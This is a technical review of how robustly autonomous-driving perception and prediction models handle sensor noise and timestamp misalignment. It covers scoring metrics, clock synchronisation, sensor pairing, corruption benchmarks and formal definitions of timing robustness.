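# Robustness of autonomous-driving perception and prediction models to sensor noise and timestamp misalignment

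## What do driving models take in, and how do errors enter?

An automated car relies on two groups of machine-learning models to follow the traffic around it. Perception models turn readings from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that uses laser pulses to measure distance and produce a cloud of 3D points) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction models use the recent movements of those objects to estimate the paths they may follow over the next few seconds. A model is robust if it keeps most of its accuracy when the values or timing of its inputs get worse. Sensor noise is random error in a reading, such as a pixel that is slightly too bright or a laser point that is a few centimetres too far away. Timestamp misalignment occurs when a reading reaches the model late or has the wrong capture time, so the model combines readings from different moments as if they were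 simultaneous.

Researchers mostly train and test driving models on data with little sensor noise or timestamp misalignment. In *The Matter of Time*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) draw on four years of building synchronisation systems for commercial robots and cars. They point out that popular datasets are synchronised in advance so that researchers can concentrate on algorithms, but that vehicles in service don't provide pre-synchronised data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) adds that the best-known datasets were recorded with expensive cars designed to minimise hardware errors.

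### From sensors to predicted paths

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes the driving computer of a production vehicle. The cameras deliver an image every 33 ms and the LiDAR a point cloud every 50 ms. The car also carries five radars, a satellite positioning receiver and inertial sensors. A neural network first extracts features from each camera image. A second stage projects these features onto a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the surroundings, and combines them with the LiDAR and radar data, a step called fusion. Further software tracks objects and lanes, and a planner returns the car's intended path as 50 points spaced 0.1 s apart. The process restarts every 100 ms, but one pass from the camera's shutter to the planner's output takes 296 ms on average. Even when every part works correctly,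 the car therefore acts on camera images that are about 0.3 s old. The age of a reading when a model uses it is called its staleness.

A detector takes in images, point clouds and radar returns, and outputs 3D boxes. Each box has a class such as car or pedestrian, a centre, a size, a heading, a confidence value and usually a speed. The boxes don't show which car in one frame is the same car in the next, so a tracker links them and outputs a track for each road user, containing its recorded past positions, speeds and headings.

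The predictor starts from these tracks and usually a detailed lane map. *RESET* (2023) describes each example in Argoverse 2, a standard dataset for the task, as an 11-second recording of road users that the recording car detected and tracked, sampled ten times a second. *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024) reports that the first 5 seconds are observed and the remaining 6 are to be predicted. The model therefore receives 50 past positions per road user and must predict 60 future ones.

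In this kind of modular system, the predictor has no image or point cloud to check a track against. Small position errors can also turn into large speed errors. Suppose a tracker estimated speed from two positions 0.1 s apart, each with a random error of 0.1 m. The speed would be off by about 1.4 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Real trackers reduce this error by smoothing over many frames, but they then respond more slowly when a car brakes.

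### How researchers score detection and prediction

Many of the detection results in this field come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 s each, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). The LiDAR spins 20 times a second, but only two frames a second, called keyframes, are labelled. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes keyframes as the frames at which all sensors are synchronised, so the standard score covers the best-timed moments in the recording.

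The main score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the centre of a real object of the same class. Accepting lower-confidence boxes finds more real objects but also adds more false detections, and average precision summarises that trade-off as one number between 0 and 1. nuScenes computes average precision for each of ten classes at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then averages the results to get mAP.

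The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five errors to this, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (whether a car is parked or moving, for instance):

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

A detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20 has an NDS of (3.0 + 3.6) / 10 = 0.66. If its mAP halves to 0.30 and the five errors do not change, its NDS falls only 23%, to 0.51. Two studies can therefore report very different damage from the same fault if one uses mAP and the other uses NDS.

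Prediction models usually return several possible paths, often six, because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight. minADE is the average distance in metres between the true path and the best predicted path, and minFDE is the distance at the final point; lower is better for both. *RESET* picks the best path by its endpoint. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted endpoint lies within 2 m of the true one. All three metrics score only the best of several predictions, so even when minFDE is 1 m, the path the model rated most likely may end more than 1 m from the true endpoint.

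### Where noise arises

Photons reach a camera pixel at random moments, and the resulting shot noise dominates in bright scenes, according to *Cubic Range Error Model for Stereo Vision with Illuminators* (2018). The photon count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so the count typically varies by about 1% at a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average and by 10% at one that collects 100. In dim light, noise that does not depend on the light outweighs shot noise. Some camera noise changes from image to image, while fixed-pattern noise stays at the same pixels. The lens and the image-processing chip also introduce faults, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists drifting focus, wrong white balance and incomplete noise reduction among them.

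Shot noise also dominates in automotive LiDAR, as *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes. In the point cloud that a detector receives, the most common effect is missing points. *ISETAuto* (2021) attributes most LiDAR noise to lost energy, which leaves the returning pulse too weak to register. The two accounts are consistent, because a weak pulse is harder to distinguish from random fluctuations in the receiver. Missing points therefore cluster on particular objects. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* shows a rainy scene in which a black car returned almost no points while a white car beside it looked normal.

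Radar has a thermal noise floor that rises with the receiver's bandwidth and temperature, but unwanted echoes cause more troublesome errors. Rain and the road surface scatter energy back and can hide a real target. Reflections off infrastructure take a longer path to the receiver and appear as ghost targets. Roadside vegetation also absorbs the signal. Averaging reduces random noise but may not remove a ghost target, because the ghost can persist from frame to frame.

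Vibration and loose mountings also shift the angle or position of a camera relative to the LiDAR. The image and point cloud then no longer line up, as with a timing error, but this misalignment doesn't disappear when nothing is moving, as one caused by timing would.

### Four timing faults

Each sensor reading has a capture time, a timestamp in its message header, and an arrival time at the computer. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) uses *u* for the true capture time and *t* for the timestamp. Of the two, the car's software has only *t*. The table shows invented values for three LiDAR scans captured at 100, 200 and 300 ms, with a normal transport time of 30 ms.

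| Condition | Timestamps (ms) | Arrival times (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100, 200, 300 | 130, 230, 330 |
| Constant clock offset | 120, 220, 320 | 130, 230, 330 |
| Timing jitter | 104, 219, 308 | 130, 230, 330 |
| Late arrival, correct timestamp | 100, 200, 300 | 130, 310, 330 |
| Wrong timestamp on good data | 100, 100, 300 | 130, 230, 330 |

A constant offset shifts every timestamp by the same amount, so engineers can subtract it once they know its size. Jitter varies from reading to reading, so subtracting a constant doesn't remove it. Real systems often have both. *FoMo* (2026), a dataset from an off-road robot, measured timestamp error by filming a stream of barcodes that encoded the current time and comparing each code with the timestamp on its image. Over 15 minutes, the timestamps ran 51.48 ms late on average, with a standard deviation of 8.78 ms. Correcting for the average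 would remove most of the error, but the remaining scatter would correspond to about a quarter of a metre of travel at motorway speed.

Much jitter arises because software timestamps readings when they arrive. *The Syncline Model* (Jellum, Bryne and colleagues, 2022) notes that a common type of USB adapter can hold data for up to 16 ms, and that timestamping on arrival under an ordinary operating system can be wrong by hundreds of milliseconds.

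An offset between two clocks can make a speed estimate wrong even when both positions are exact. Liu and colleagues describe two roadside units that observed the same object 501 ms and about 3.2 m apart, giving a speed of 6.30 m/s. When one unit's clock was off by 849 ms, the same positions gave 2.34 m/s.

A reading that arrives late with a correct timestamp is the easiest fault to handle, because the software can work out how old the reading is. The software can wait for the reading, drop it, or estimate where the detected objects are now. The computer that Saito and colleagues describe makes this estimate for its secondary detectors by assuming that each object kept a constant velocity.

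When only the timestamp is wrong, every pixel or point is still sound, so the sensor data itself doesn't reveal the error. This can happen when a sensor stream sticks and the computer keeps using an old frame as if it were new. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* attributes timing faults to unstable car computers, brief bandwidth shortages and failed connections, and reports that in rare cases a stream can stick for over a minute.

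### What clock synchronisation provides

The usual remedy for clock offsets is the generalised Precision Time Protocol (gPTP), which the standard IEEE 802.1AS defines. It gives the devices on a car's Ethernet network a common time. Rodrigues and Lv (2022), in *Synchronization in Time-Sensitive Networking*, set out how it works. The network first settles on one clock, the grandmaster, either by comparing clock quality or by a fixed configuration. Each device then measures how long a message takes to cross the cable to its neighbour. The device sends a request at time *t1* on its own clock; the neighbour receives it at *t2* and replies at *t3* on the neighbour's clock; the reply arrives at *t4*. With *r* as the ratio of the two clocks' speeds, the cable delay is

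D = ½ [r (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)]

Suppose the request leaves at 100 µs on the local clock and reaches the grandmaster at 700 µs on the grandmaster's clock. The reply leaves at 750 µs on the grandmaster's clock and arrives at 152 µs on the local clock. With *r* equal to 1, the round trip took 52 µs, and the grandmaster held the message for 50 µs of that. The remaining 2 µs is cable delay, or 1 µs each way, so the local clock is 599 µs behind. The grandmaster regularly sends out its time, and every relay on the route adds the cable delay and the time the message spent inside the relay, so distant devices also receive a corrected value. Halving the cable delay assumes that it is equal in both directions, and a known asymmetry needs a separate correction.

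IEEE's *Time-Sensitive Networking for Automotive In-Vehicle Communications* puts the accuracy of such protocols below a microsecond. The older Network Time Protocol, which runs in software, is much less accurate. In the first product of Liu and colleagues, it left variations of up to 20 ms between sensors, and switching to the Precision Time Protocol reduced them to about 100 µs. Carmakers have not yet settled on one synchronisation method. The first IEEE profile for time-sensitive networks in cars, 802.1DG, appeared in June 2025, according to IEEE 802.1's *P802.1DG* page. The profile permits several methods. An amendment would specify how cars use 802.1AS, and its draft request, IEEE 802.1's *P802.1DGei*, gives a projected completion date of July 2030.

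Devices that share a synchronised clock can still record the wrong time for a measurement. The computer in *FoMo* had a synchronised clock throughout, but its camera timestamps were 51 ms late because the camera's driver attached them after the shutter opened. Liu and colleagues therefore treat simultaneous triggering and accurate timestamps as separate requirements, and take each timestamp as close to the sensor as the hardware allows.

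### Pairing by nearest timestamp

Even with perfect timestamps, cameras and LiDAR would often capture data at different times. Cameras typically run at 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDAR at 10 to 20, and Sobhani and Kim (2025) observe in *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* that the hardware does not offer arbitrary sampling periods. If a 30 Hz camera and a 20 Hz LiDAR start together, the camera captures at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100 ms, and the LiDAR at 0, 50 and 100 ms. Every second scan falls midway between two images, 16.7 ms from each. If the sensors start at slightly different moments, their captures may never coincide. A spinning LiDAR also takes the full 50 ms to complete one turn, so a single timestamp per scan is a simplification.

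Fusion software therefore has to choose which sensor messages to pair. In Shahriar and colleagues' model, it keeps recent messages from each sensor in a buffer. It matches a camera image with timestamp *t_C* to the LiDAR scan whose timestamp *t_L* makes |t_C − t_L| smallest, and accepts the pair if the difference is no larger than a tolerance τ. A tool in ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, works on this principle, with a tolerance parameter named "slop". The documentation of ROS's *message_filters package* advises against substituting arrival times for missing timestamps, because messages arrive with unpredictable delays. The driving system in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) has a generous tolerance, treating messages up to 100 ms apart as synchronised.

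*Runtime Verification Containers for Publish/Subscribe Networks* (2024) explains that ROS also has an ApproximateTime policy, which looks for the best match without a fixed threshold and uses each message only once. Close matching adds delay because messages wait in the buffer until matching ones arrive. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes a newer policy, LatestTime, which favours frequent output but does not guarantee a limit on the time difference. Choosing when to start a fusion step involves the same trade-off. Sobhani and Kim distinguish steps that run on a timer, steps that wait for every input, and steps that run as soon as any input arrives. Waiting for every input can bring the capture times closer together, but the earliest reading gets older during the wait.

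These rules compare only timestamps, not the images or points themselves, but the model is affected by the true gap |u_C − u_L|. Suppose the LiDAR's timestamps are 100 ms late. A camera image captured at 200 ms is stamped 200 ms, but the scan captured at the same moment is stamped 300 ms, and the scan captured at 100 ms is stamped 200 ms. The software finds a difference of zero and fuses the image with a scan that is 100 ms too old. Cutting the tolerance to 1 ms would change nothing, because the reported difference is already zero. In general, the true gap can be as large as the tolerance plus the timestamp errors of both sensors. If both sensors' timestamps are late by the same amount, the software pairs the images and scans correctly but underestimates how old they are.

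### From time to distance

Jellum and colleagues give a rule for turning a timing error into a position error. With speed *v*, turn rate ω in radians per second, distance to the object *d* and timing error τ,

position error ≈ v τ + d ω τ

At a relative speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 50 ms timing error shifts an object's measured position by 1.5 m. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, it rotates 1 degree in 50 ms, which shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m. The table applies both conversions to the timing values above.

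| Source of the time difference | Time | At 30 m/s | Turning at 20°/s, object at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of gPTP accuracy, per IEEE | 1 µs | 0.03 mm | 0.02 mm |
| Precision Time Protocol, Liu and colleagues | 100 µs | 3 mm | 2 mm |
| 30 Hz camera and 20 Hz LiDAR, worst pair | 16.7 ms | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| Network Time Protocol, Liu and colleagues | 20 ms | 0.6 m | 0.35 m |
| Late camera timestamps, *FoMo* | 51.5 ms | 1.5 m | 0.9 m |
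| Pairing tolerance of 100 ms | 100 ms | 3 m | 1.7 m |
| Shutter to planner, Saito and colleagues | 296 ms | 8.9 m | 5.2 m |

The last two columns should not simply be added, because the large linear error occurs on motorways and the large angular error occurs at junctions. A car turning at 20 degrees per second while travelling at 30 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of 10.5 m/s², which is more than gravity and more than ordinary tyres can supply. In a turn at 10 m/s, a 50 ms offset gives about 0.5 m of linear error plus 0.9 m of angular error. Software can also correct older data for the car's own known movement (ego-motion compensation). If the timestamps are right, this realigns buildings and parked cars, but it does not correct for the movement of other road users.

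The rule also shows when timing error matters more than sensor noise. For a car, Jellum and colleagues assume a speed of 30 m/s, a turn rate of 17.3 degrees per second, objects at 50 m and an arbitrary sensor error of 0.1 m, which puts the threshold at about 2.2 ms. They add the linear and angular terms as a worst case, close to the limit of grip. On a straight road, the threshold is 3.3 ms. They checked the rule only in simulation, but the margin is wide because gPTP's timing error is far below both thresholds and the error from a late driver timestamp is far above them.

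When detections are judged by box overlap, the displacement they can tolerate depends on the size of the object. Liu and colleagues measure the overlap between the camera box and the LiDAR box as the shared area divided by the total area. For two equal boxes of length *L* that slide apart by *s* along their length, this is (L − s)/(L + s), which drops to one half when *s* reaches a third of *L*. For their 4.09 m vehicle that is 1.36 m, which gives the tolerances they report of 68 ms at 20 m/s and 34 ms at 40 m/s. At 30 m/s the limit is 45 ms, so an error of 50 ms exceeds it. A pedestrian whose box is 0.6 m deep reaches the same overlap limit after a displacement of 0.2 m. nuScenes instead matches boxes by centre distance and ignores size. A box 1.5 m off centre fails at the 0.5 and 1 m thresholds but counts at 2 and 4 m, so a detector that misplaced every box by that much could keep up to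 half of its mAP.

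## How is a robustness test built?

Recording thousands of real sensor faults and labelling every object in them would cost too much, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, explain. Researchers therefore usually take clean recordings and damage them on purpose. They call each deliberate error a corruption. Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, built a typical test for detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data:

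1. They started from a clean, labelled dataset, nuScenes.
2. They chose ten corruptions: darkness, overexposure, missing LiDAR points, missing LiDAR beams, missing camera images, motion blur, fog, snow, and misalignment between the sensors in space and in time.
3. They gave each corruption three severity levels. In fog, visibility falls from 300 m to 150 m and then to 50 m. When beams go missing, the 32-beam LiDAR keeps 16, 8 or 4 of them.
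4. They ran five published detectors on the corrupted data without retraining them.
5. They reported how much of its clean accuracy (its score on the original data) each detector kept. This share is the detector's retention: the score under corruption divided by clean accuracy.

The labels normally stay unchanged, because a sensor failure does not change where the cars are. This can make a test very strict. One corruption in *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) imitates the weak echoes of dark vehicles by deleting LiDAR points from them, but keeps their boxes in the labels. A detector's score then drops if it misses a car that the LiDAR barely registered.

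### From ImageNet-C to driving data

The method comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions to the validation photos of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of every photo. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection images, including street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

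Most of these corruptions do not apply to a laser sensor, so Kong and colleagues designed eight for LiDAR: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk from other LiDARs, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor model. In the same year, Dong and colleagues defined 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR. Song and colleagues report that Dong's group applied these at five severity levels to nuScenes and two other driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo, and named the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

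The 2023 benchmarks are still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), for example, tests its detector on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Newer benchmarks mostly add combinations of faults. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tests six 3D detectors and four models that draw detailed road maps against 16 corruption types and combinations that affect the camera, the LiDAR or both. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) applies a similar set of 13 to map models alone.

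Three different test sets are called KITTI-C, so a set's name alone does not identify it. One is Dong and colleagues' version, another is in *Robo3D*, and the third is in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023).

| Test set | Sensors | Corruptions | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, Dong and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR | 27 across their three sets | 5 |
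| KITTI-C, Kong and colleagues | LiDAR | 8 | 3 |
| KITTI-C, Gao and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR | 13 | 3 for most, 5 for time delays |

*Robo3D* also has its own nuScenes-C. Even across Dong and colleagues' benchmarks, the scores measure different things, because the 2026 detector paper reports average precision for cars alone on KITTI-C and mAP over all classes on nuScenes-C.

### Formulas for robustness

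Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a reference model, the older image classifier AlexNet. Let *E(c,s)* be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E(c,s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c,s)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this ratio over all 15 corruptions and is usually given as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. SqueezeNet, a small network, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photos (41.8% against 43.5%), but its mCE was 104.4.

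A model can also lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error that counts only the additional errors:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s [E(c,s) − E_clean] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(c,s) − E_AlexNet,clean]

By the relative measure, robustness did not improve from AlexNet to the ResNet networks and possibly declined. The mCE alone would suggest a large gain, since ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7.

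*Robo3D* adapts the first formula to driving by replacing the error with 1 minus accuracy and AlexNet with CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector. Its second measure, the resilience rate, is retention averaged over three severity levels. MultiCorrupt calls the same quantity resistance ability (RA). With *M* as mAP or NDS and *N* as the number of corruptions,

RA_c = ⅓ Σ_s M(c,s) / M_clean

mRA = (1/N) Σ_c RA_c

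MultiCorrupt's relative resistance ability (RRA) compares a detector with a baseline, the fusion detector BEVFusion:

RRA_c = Σ_s M(c,s) / Σ_s M_baseline(c,s) − 1

mRRA = (1/N) Σ_c RRA_c

RRA does not include accuracy on clean data. A positive value means the detector scored higher than the baseline on the corrupted data, but it may still have lost more of its own accuracy than the baseline did.

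Dong and colleagues define relative corruption error as (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean, where AP_cor is average precision over all corruptions and severities. This equals 1 minus retention and is simpler than Hendrycks and Dietterich's ratio, with no baseline. Song and colleagues describe a LiDAR benchmark in which mCE means the drop in accuracy, without any division.

Suppose a corruption lowers detector A's score from 70 to 49 mAP and detector B's from 60 to 45. In the table, A is the baseline for any formula that needs one.

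| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under corruption | 49 | 45 | A |
| Points lost | 21 | 15 | B |
| Retention, or resistance ability | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| Relative corruption error, Dong and colleagues | 30% | 25% | B |
| Corruption error | 100% | 108% | A |
| Relative corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich | 100% | 71% | B |
| Relative resistance ability | 0 | −0.08 | A |

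B retains more of its accuracy, but A is still the more accurate detector under the fault, so a car that had to drive in those conditions would be better off with A. Retention is more useful for judging which design resists damage, or whether B might overtake A if the fault got worse. A study that reports only retention or only accuracy under the fault gives an incomplete comparison, though a reader who has retention and clean accuracy can multiply them to get accuracy under the fault.

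The choice of baseline can change which model has the lower mean corruption error, although Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do. For a single corruption, changing the baseline rescales every model's score equally, so the ranking stays the same. A mean over several corruptions gives more weight to those the baseline handles well, so the ranking can change. Suppose model X has error rates of 0.3 and 0.6 under two corruptions and model Y has 0.4 and 0.5. Against a baseline with errors of 0.4 and 0.8, X has the lower mean corruption error, 0.75 to Y's 0.81. Against a baseline with errors of 0.8 and 0.5, Y has the lower one, 0.75 to X's 0.79.

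None of these averages estimates accuracy on the road. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in reality, but mCE weights all 15 corruption types equally. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* applies faults to a whole dataset, though it acknowledges that they rarely happen. Song and colleagues add that AP_cor cannot be directly compared across kinds of detector, because a LiDAR-only model is not tested on the camera corruptions.

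### Three ways to imitate a timing fault

Testers can add noise directly to a recorded image or point cloud. A timing fault is harder to simulate because the error it causes depends on what moved during the time offset.

Gao and colleagues replace one sensor's data with an older frame from the same recording. At time *t* the model receives the current image but the LiDAR scan from *t* − Δt, or the reverse, with Δt between 0.1 and 0.5 s. The displacements between the two frames therefore come from how objects really moved. They apply the delays only to trackers because they consider their other two tasks, object detection and depth completion, not time-sensitive. Excluding detectors that fuse sensors is questionable, since an old scan and a current image show moving objects in different positions whether or not the model tracks them.

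Frame replacement can only produce offsets that are multiples of the frame period, which is 100 ms in KITTI. The 16.7 ms mismatch between a 30 Hz camera and a 20 Hz LiDAR is smaller than that, and so is the 51 ms delay in the camera timestamps in *FoMo*. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, produce 5 ms steps by interpolation. They generate intermediate camera images with a neural network and linearly interpolate the LiDAR detector's boxes. They don't need to interpolate the point cloud because their system detects objects separately in each sensor's data and combines only the boxes. A model that fuses LiDAR features inside the network would need interpolated points as well.

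The LiDAR-camera fusion benchmark freezes a sensor by repeating its previous frame. An initial test used nine severity levels, defined by the percentage of stuck frames. Accuracy fell linearly as that percentage rose, so the benchmark keeps a single level at which half of all frames are stuck. MultiCorrupt also freezes frames, with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

These levels describe how often a sensor freezes, which only indirectly indicates how old the data is. If each frame froze independently with probability *p* and the model kept receiving the last fresh frame, the data would be p/(1 − p) frames old on average, or 0.25, 0.67 and 1.5 frames at MultiCorrupt's three levels. At the highest level, about 22% of readings would be at least three frames old, while 40% would be fresh. A score from this mix of ages can show how well a detector works with an unreliable connection, but it can't be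 converted into the loss caused by a constant offset of, for example, 100 ms.

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, shift the whole LiDAR cloud sideways and lengthways by a random distance while the image stays fixed. They draw the shift from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution and describe the result as temporal misalignment. However, a time offset displaces objects in the same frame by different amounts, because by the rule from Jellum and colleagues, the displacement depends on relative speed, turn rate and distance.

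In this example, a car travels straight at 15 m/s, and its LiDAR scan is 100 ms older than its camera image. The table shows how far three objects are displaced, with and without ego-motion compensation.

| Object | No compensation | With compensation | Random shift of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 1.5 m | 0 m | 1 m |
| Car ahead at the same speed | 0 m | 1.5 m | 1 m |
| Oncoming car at 15 m/s | 3 m | 1.5 m | 1 m |

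The random shift moves all three objects equally, and would do so even if nothing in the scene were moving. Its direction is also random, whereas a real timestamp offset displaces objects along their path of relative motion. Feng and colleagues' experiment is better understood as a test of spatial misalignment, such as an error in the LiDAR's assumed position. The gain of nearly 20 points of average precision that they report for their training method should therefore be read as a gain in robustness to spatial misalignment.

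### Formal definitions of robustness to timing

A robustness claim needs both a delay in milliseconds and a limit on how much the output may change. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) proposed three definitions that combine the two. Let *f(t₁, …, tₙ)* be the fused result from readings captured at those times, *L* the difference between two results, and ε the largest acceptable difference. Perfect synchronisation at time *t\** would give *f(t\*, …, t\*)*.

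- Reference-point robustness fixes *t\** in advance. The difference must stay within ε for every combination of capture times no more than Δ away from *t\**.
- Strong sample-point robustness takes the actual capture times as given. The result must be within ε of the synchronised result at every *t\** between the earliest and the latest reading.
- Weak sample-point robustness requires this for at least one *t\** in that interval.

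In this example, an object moves at 20 m/s and ε is 1 m. The camera captures the object at 0 ms and the LiDAR at 100 ms, after it has moved 2 m. The fusion step takes the object's position from the LiDAR and only its class from the camera. The result exactly matches a synchronised capture at 100 ms, so the system meets the weak definition. It fails the strong definition because the result is 2 m off a synchronised capture at 0 ms. With a reference point at 50 ms and Δ of 50 ms, the LiDAR capture can be at most 50 ms from the reference point. The object moves 1 m in that time, so the system just passes. If the fusion step averaged the camera and LiDAR positions, it would place the object 1 m from where it was at 0 ms and meet the strong definition too.

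In this example, copying one sensor's position always satisfies the weak definition, no matter how late the other sensor is. The weak definition guarantees that the result was accurate at some time in the interval, but a planner also needs the time at which it was accurate.

All three definitions assume that perfect readings share a single capture time. The 2026 paper by Kuhse and colleagues gives a counterexample. Some systems deliberately combine two camera images taken 100 ms apart with one LiDAR scan taken halfway between them. Even when each sensor fires exactly on schedule, any reference point is at least 50 ms from one of the images, so the older definition gives an error of 50 ms for a system that is working as designed.

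Their replacement, an alignment set, is a list of rules for when each reading should occur. A rule places reading *s* at a weighted combination of other readings plus a fixed offset θ, and the misalignment is the distance from that target:

M = t_s − Σ_r w_r t_r − θ

A relative set of rules would require the second image, *c₂*, to come 100 ms after the first, *c₁*, and the scan, *l*, to fall at their midpoint, ½*c₁* + ½*c₂*. An anchored set would give *c₁*, *c₂* and *l* planned clock times of 0, 100 and 50 ms. The overall misalignment is the largest absolute deviation from any rule in the set. Suppose the readings actually occur at 3, 101 and 56 ms. The images are 98 ms apart, 2 ms less than intended, and the scan is 4 ms later than their midpoint of 52 ms, so the relative misalignment is 4 ms.

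| Definition | Readings on schedule | Readings at 3, 101 and 56 ms | The same readings, all 20 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference point at 50 ms | 50 ms | 51 ms | 71 ms |
| Anchored alignment set | 0 ms | 6 ms | 26 ms |
| Relative alignment set | 0 ms | 4 ms | 4 ms |

A delay that all the readings share does not count in the relative set. That is appropriate for checking whether the inputs match each other, but a test of a planner that needs a car's position at a particular time should use the anchored set. A system counts as robust if its output error stays within ε whenever the misalignment is at most Δ. For example, a designer could require position error to stay within 0.5 m for misalignments of up to 10 ms.

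Nobody can check every combination of capture times, so Kuhse and colleagues sampled 77,500 combinations from KITTI for each definition and threshold. This gives an estimate of the maximum error, not a guaranteed limit. Under the reference-point definition, the largest position error they found was 4.55 m for Δ of 300 ms and 4.25 m for 400 ms. The true maximum cannot fall when Δ increases, because the wider limit includes every case that the narrower one allows, so the sampling must have missed some of the worst cases. They also measure errors against the same system's output with aligned inputs, not against human labels, so a car that the detector misses with both aligned and misaligned inputs does not count as an error.

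Misalignment in milliseconds predicts the error only loosely, even when the alignment set suits the system. In an 8.5-minute drive with up to 25 ms of random jitter, the correlation between misalignment and error was 0.39 for the relative set and 0.37 for the anchored set, each with the error measure designed for it. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in error, which is roughly what we would expect given that the error also depends on motion.

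### Design choices that change the result

Robustness tests do not share a common severity scale. Gao and colleagues set fog visibility at 104, 80 and 51 m, so their mildest fog is thicker than MultiCorrupt's middle level of 150 m. The same detector would probably look less robust in their test even on identical scenes. Some scales also change two things at once. MultiCorrupt's spatial misalignment goes from 1 degree with probability 0.2 to 3 degrees with probability 0.6, so the effect of the larger angle can't be separated from the effect of misaligning more frames. Averaging over levels can also hide a collapse at one of them. A detector with retention of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 has the same mean, 0.70, as one that stays at 0.70 throughout.

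The number of simultaneous faults matters because a fusion model with one damaged sensor can still rely on the other. The LiDAR-camera fusion benchmark generates one fault at a time and proposes that when one sensor fails, a fusion model should at least match a model that uses only the remaining sensor. Meeting that standard is little evidence that a model will work in fog, which affects the camera and LiDAR together. MultiCorrupt and Gao and colleagues therefore match the fog density in the images to that in the point clouds.

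Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the tested corruptions, and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly, because their benchmark is meant to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* has the same rule. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), Dong and colleagues corrupted only the validation data. The LiDAR-camera fusion benchmark also fine-tunes models on its own fault scenarios and reports a moderate improvement. A carmaker may well want to train for known faults, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how a model handles unknown ones. Training can also overlap with the test unintentionally. CMT, the detector that did best on MultiCorrupt, had been trained with one sensor's input randomly missing, so its training partly covered the missing-camera test.

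Random draws add their own uncertainty. A benchmark can publish a fixed set of corrupted files, as ImageNet-C does, so that every model is tested on the same data. Beemelmanns and colleagues also chose this approach, and criticise the LiDAR-camera fusion benchmark for applying its faults while the data load, which makes it harder to use with different detectors. A fixed set makes comparisons fair, but it is still only one draw. How much this matters depends on the unit of randomness. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 keyframes with six images each. If a test drops each image independently with probability 0.2, the share dropped will typically vary by only about 0.2 percentage points between seeds. If it instead disables a camera for whole scenes with the same probability, there are only 150 scenes to draw from, and the share of affected scenes will typically vary by about 3 percentage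 points.

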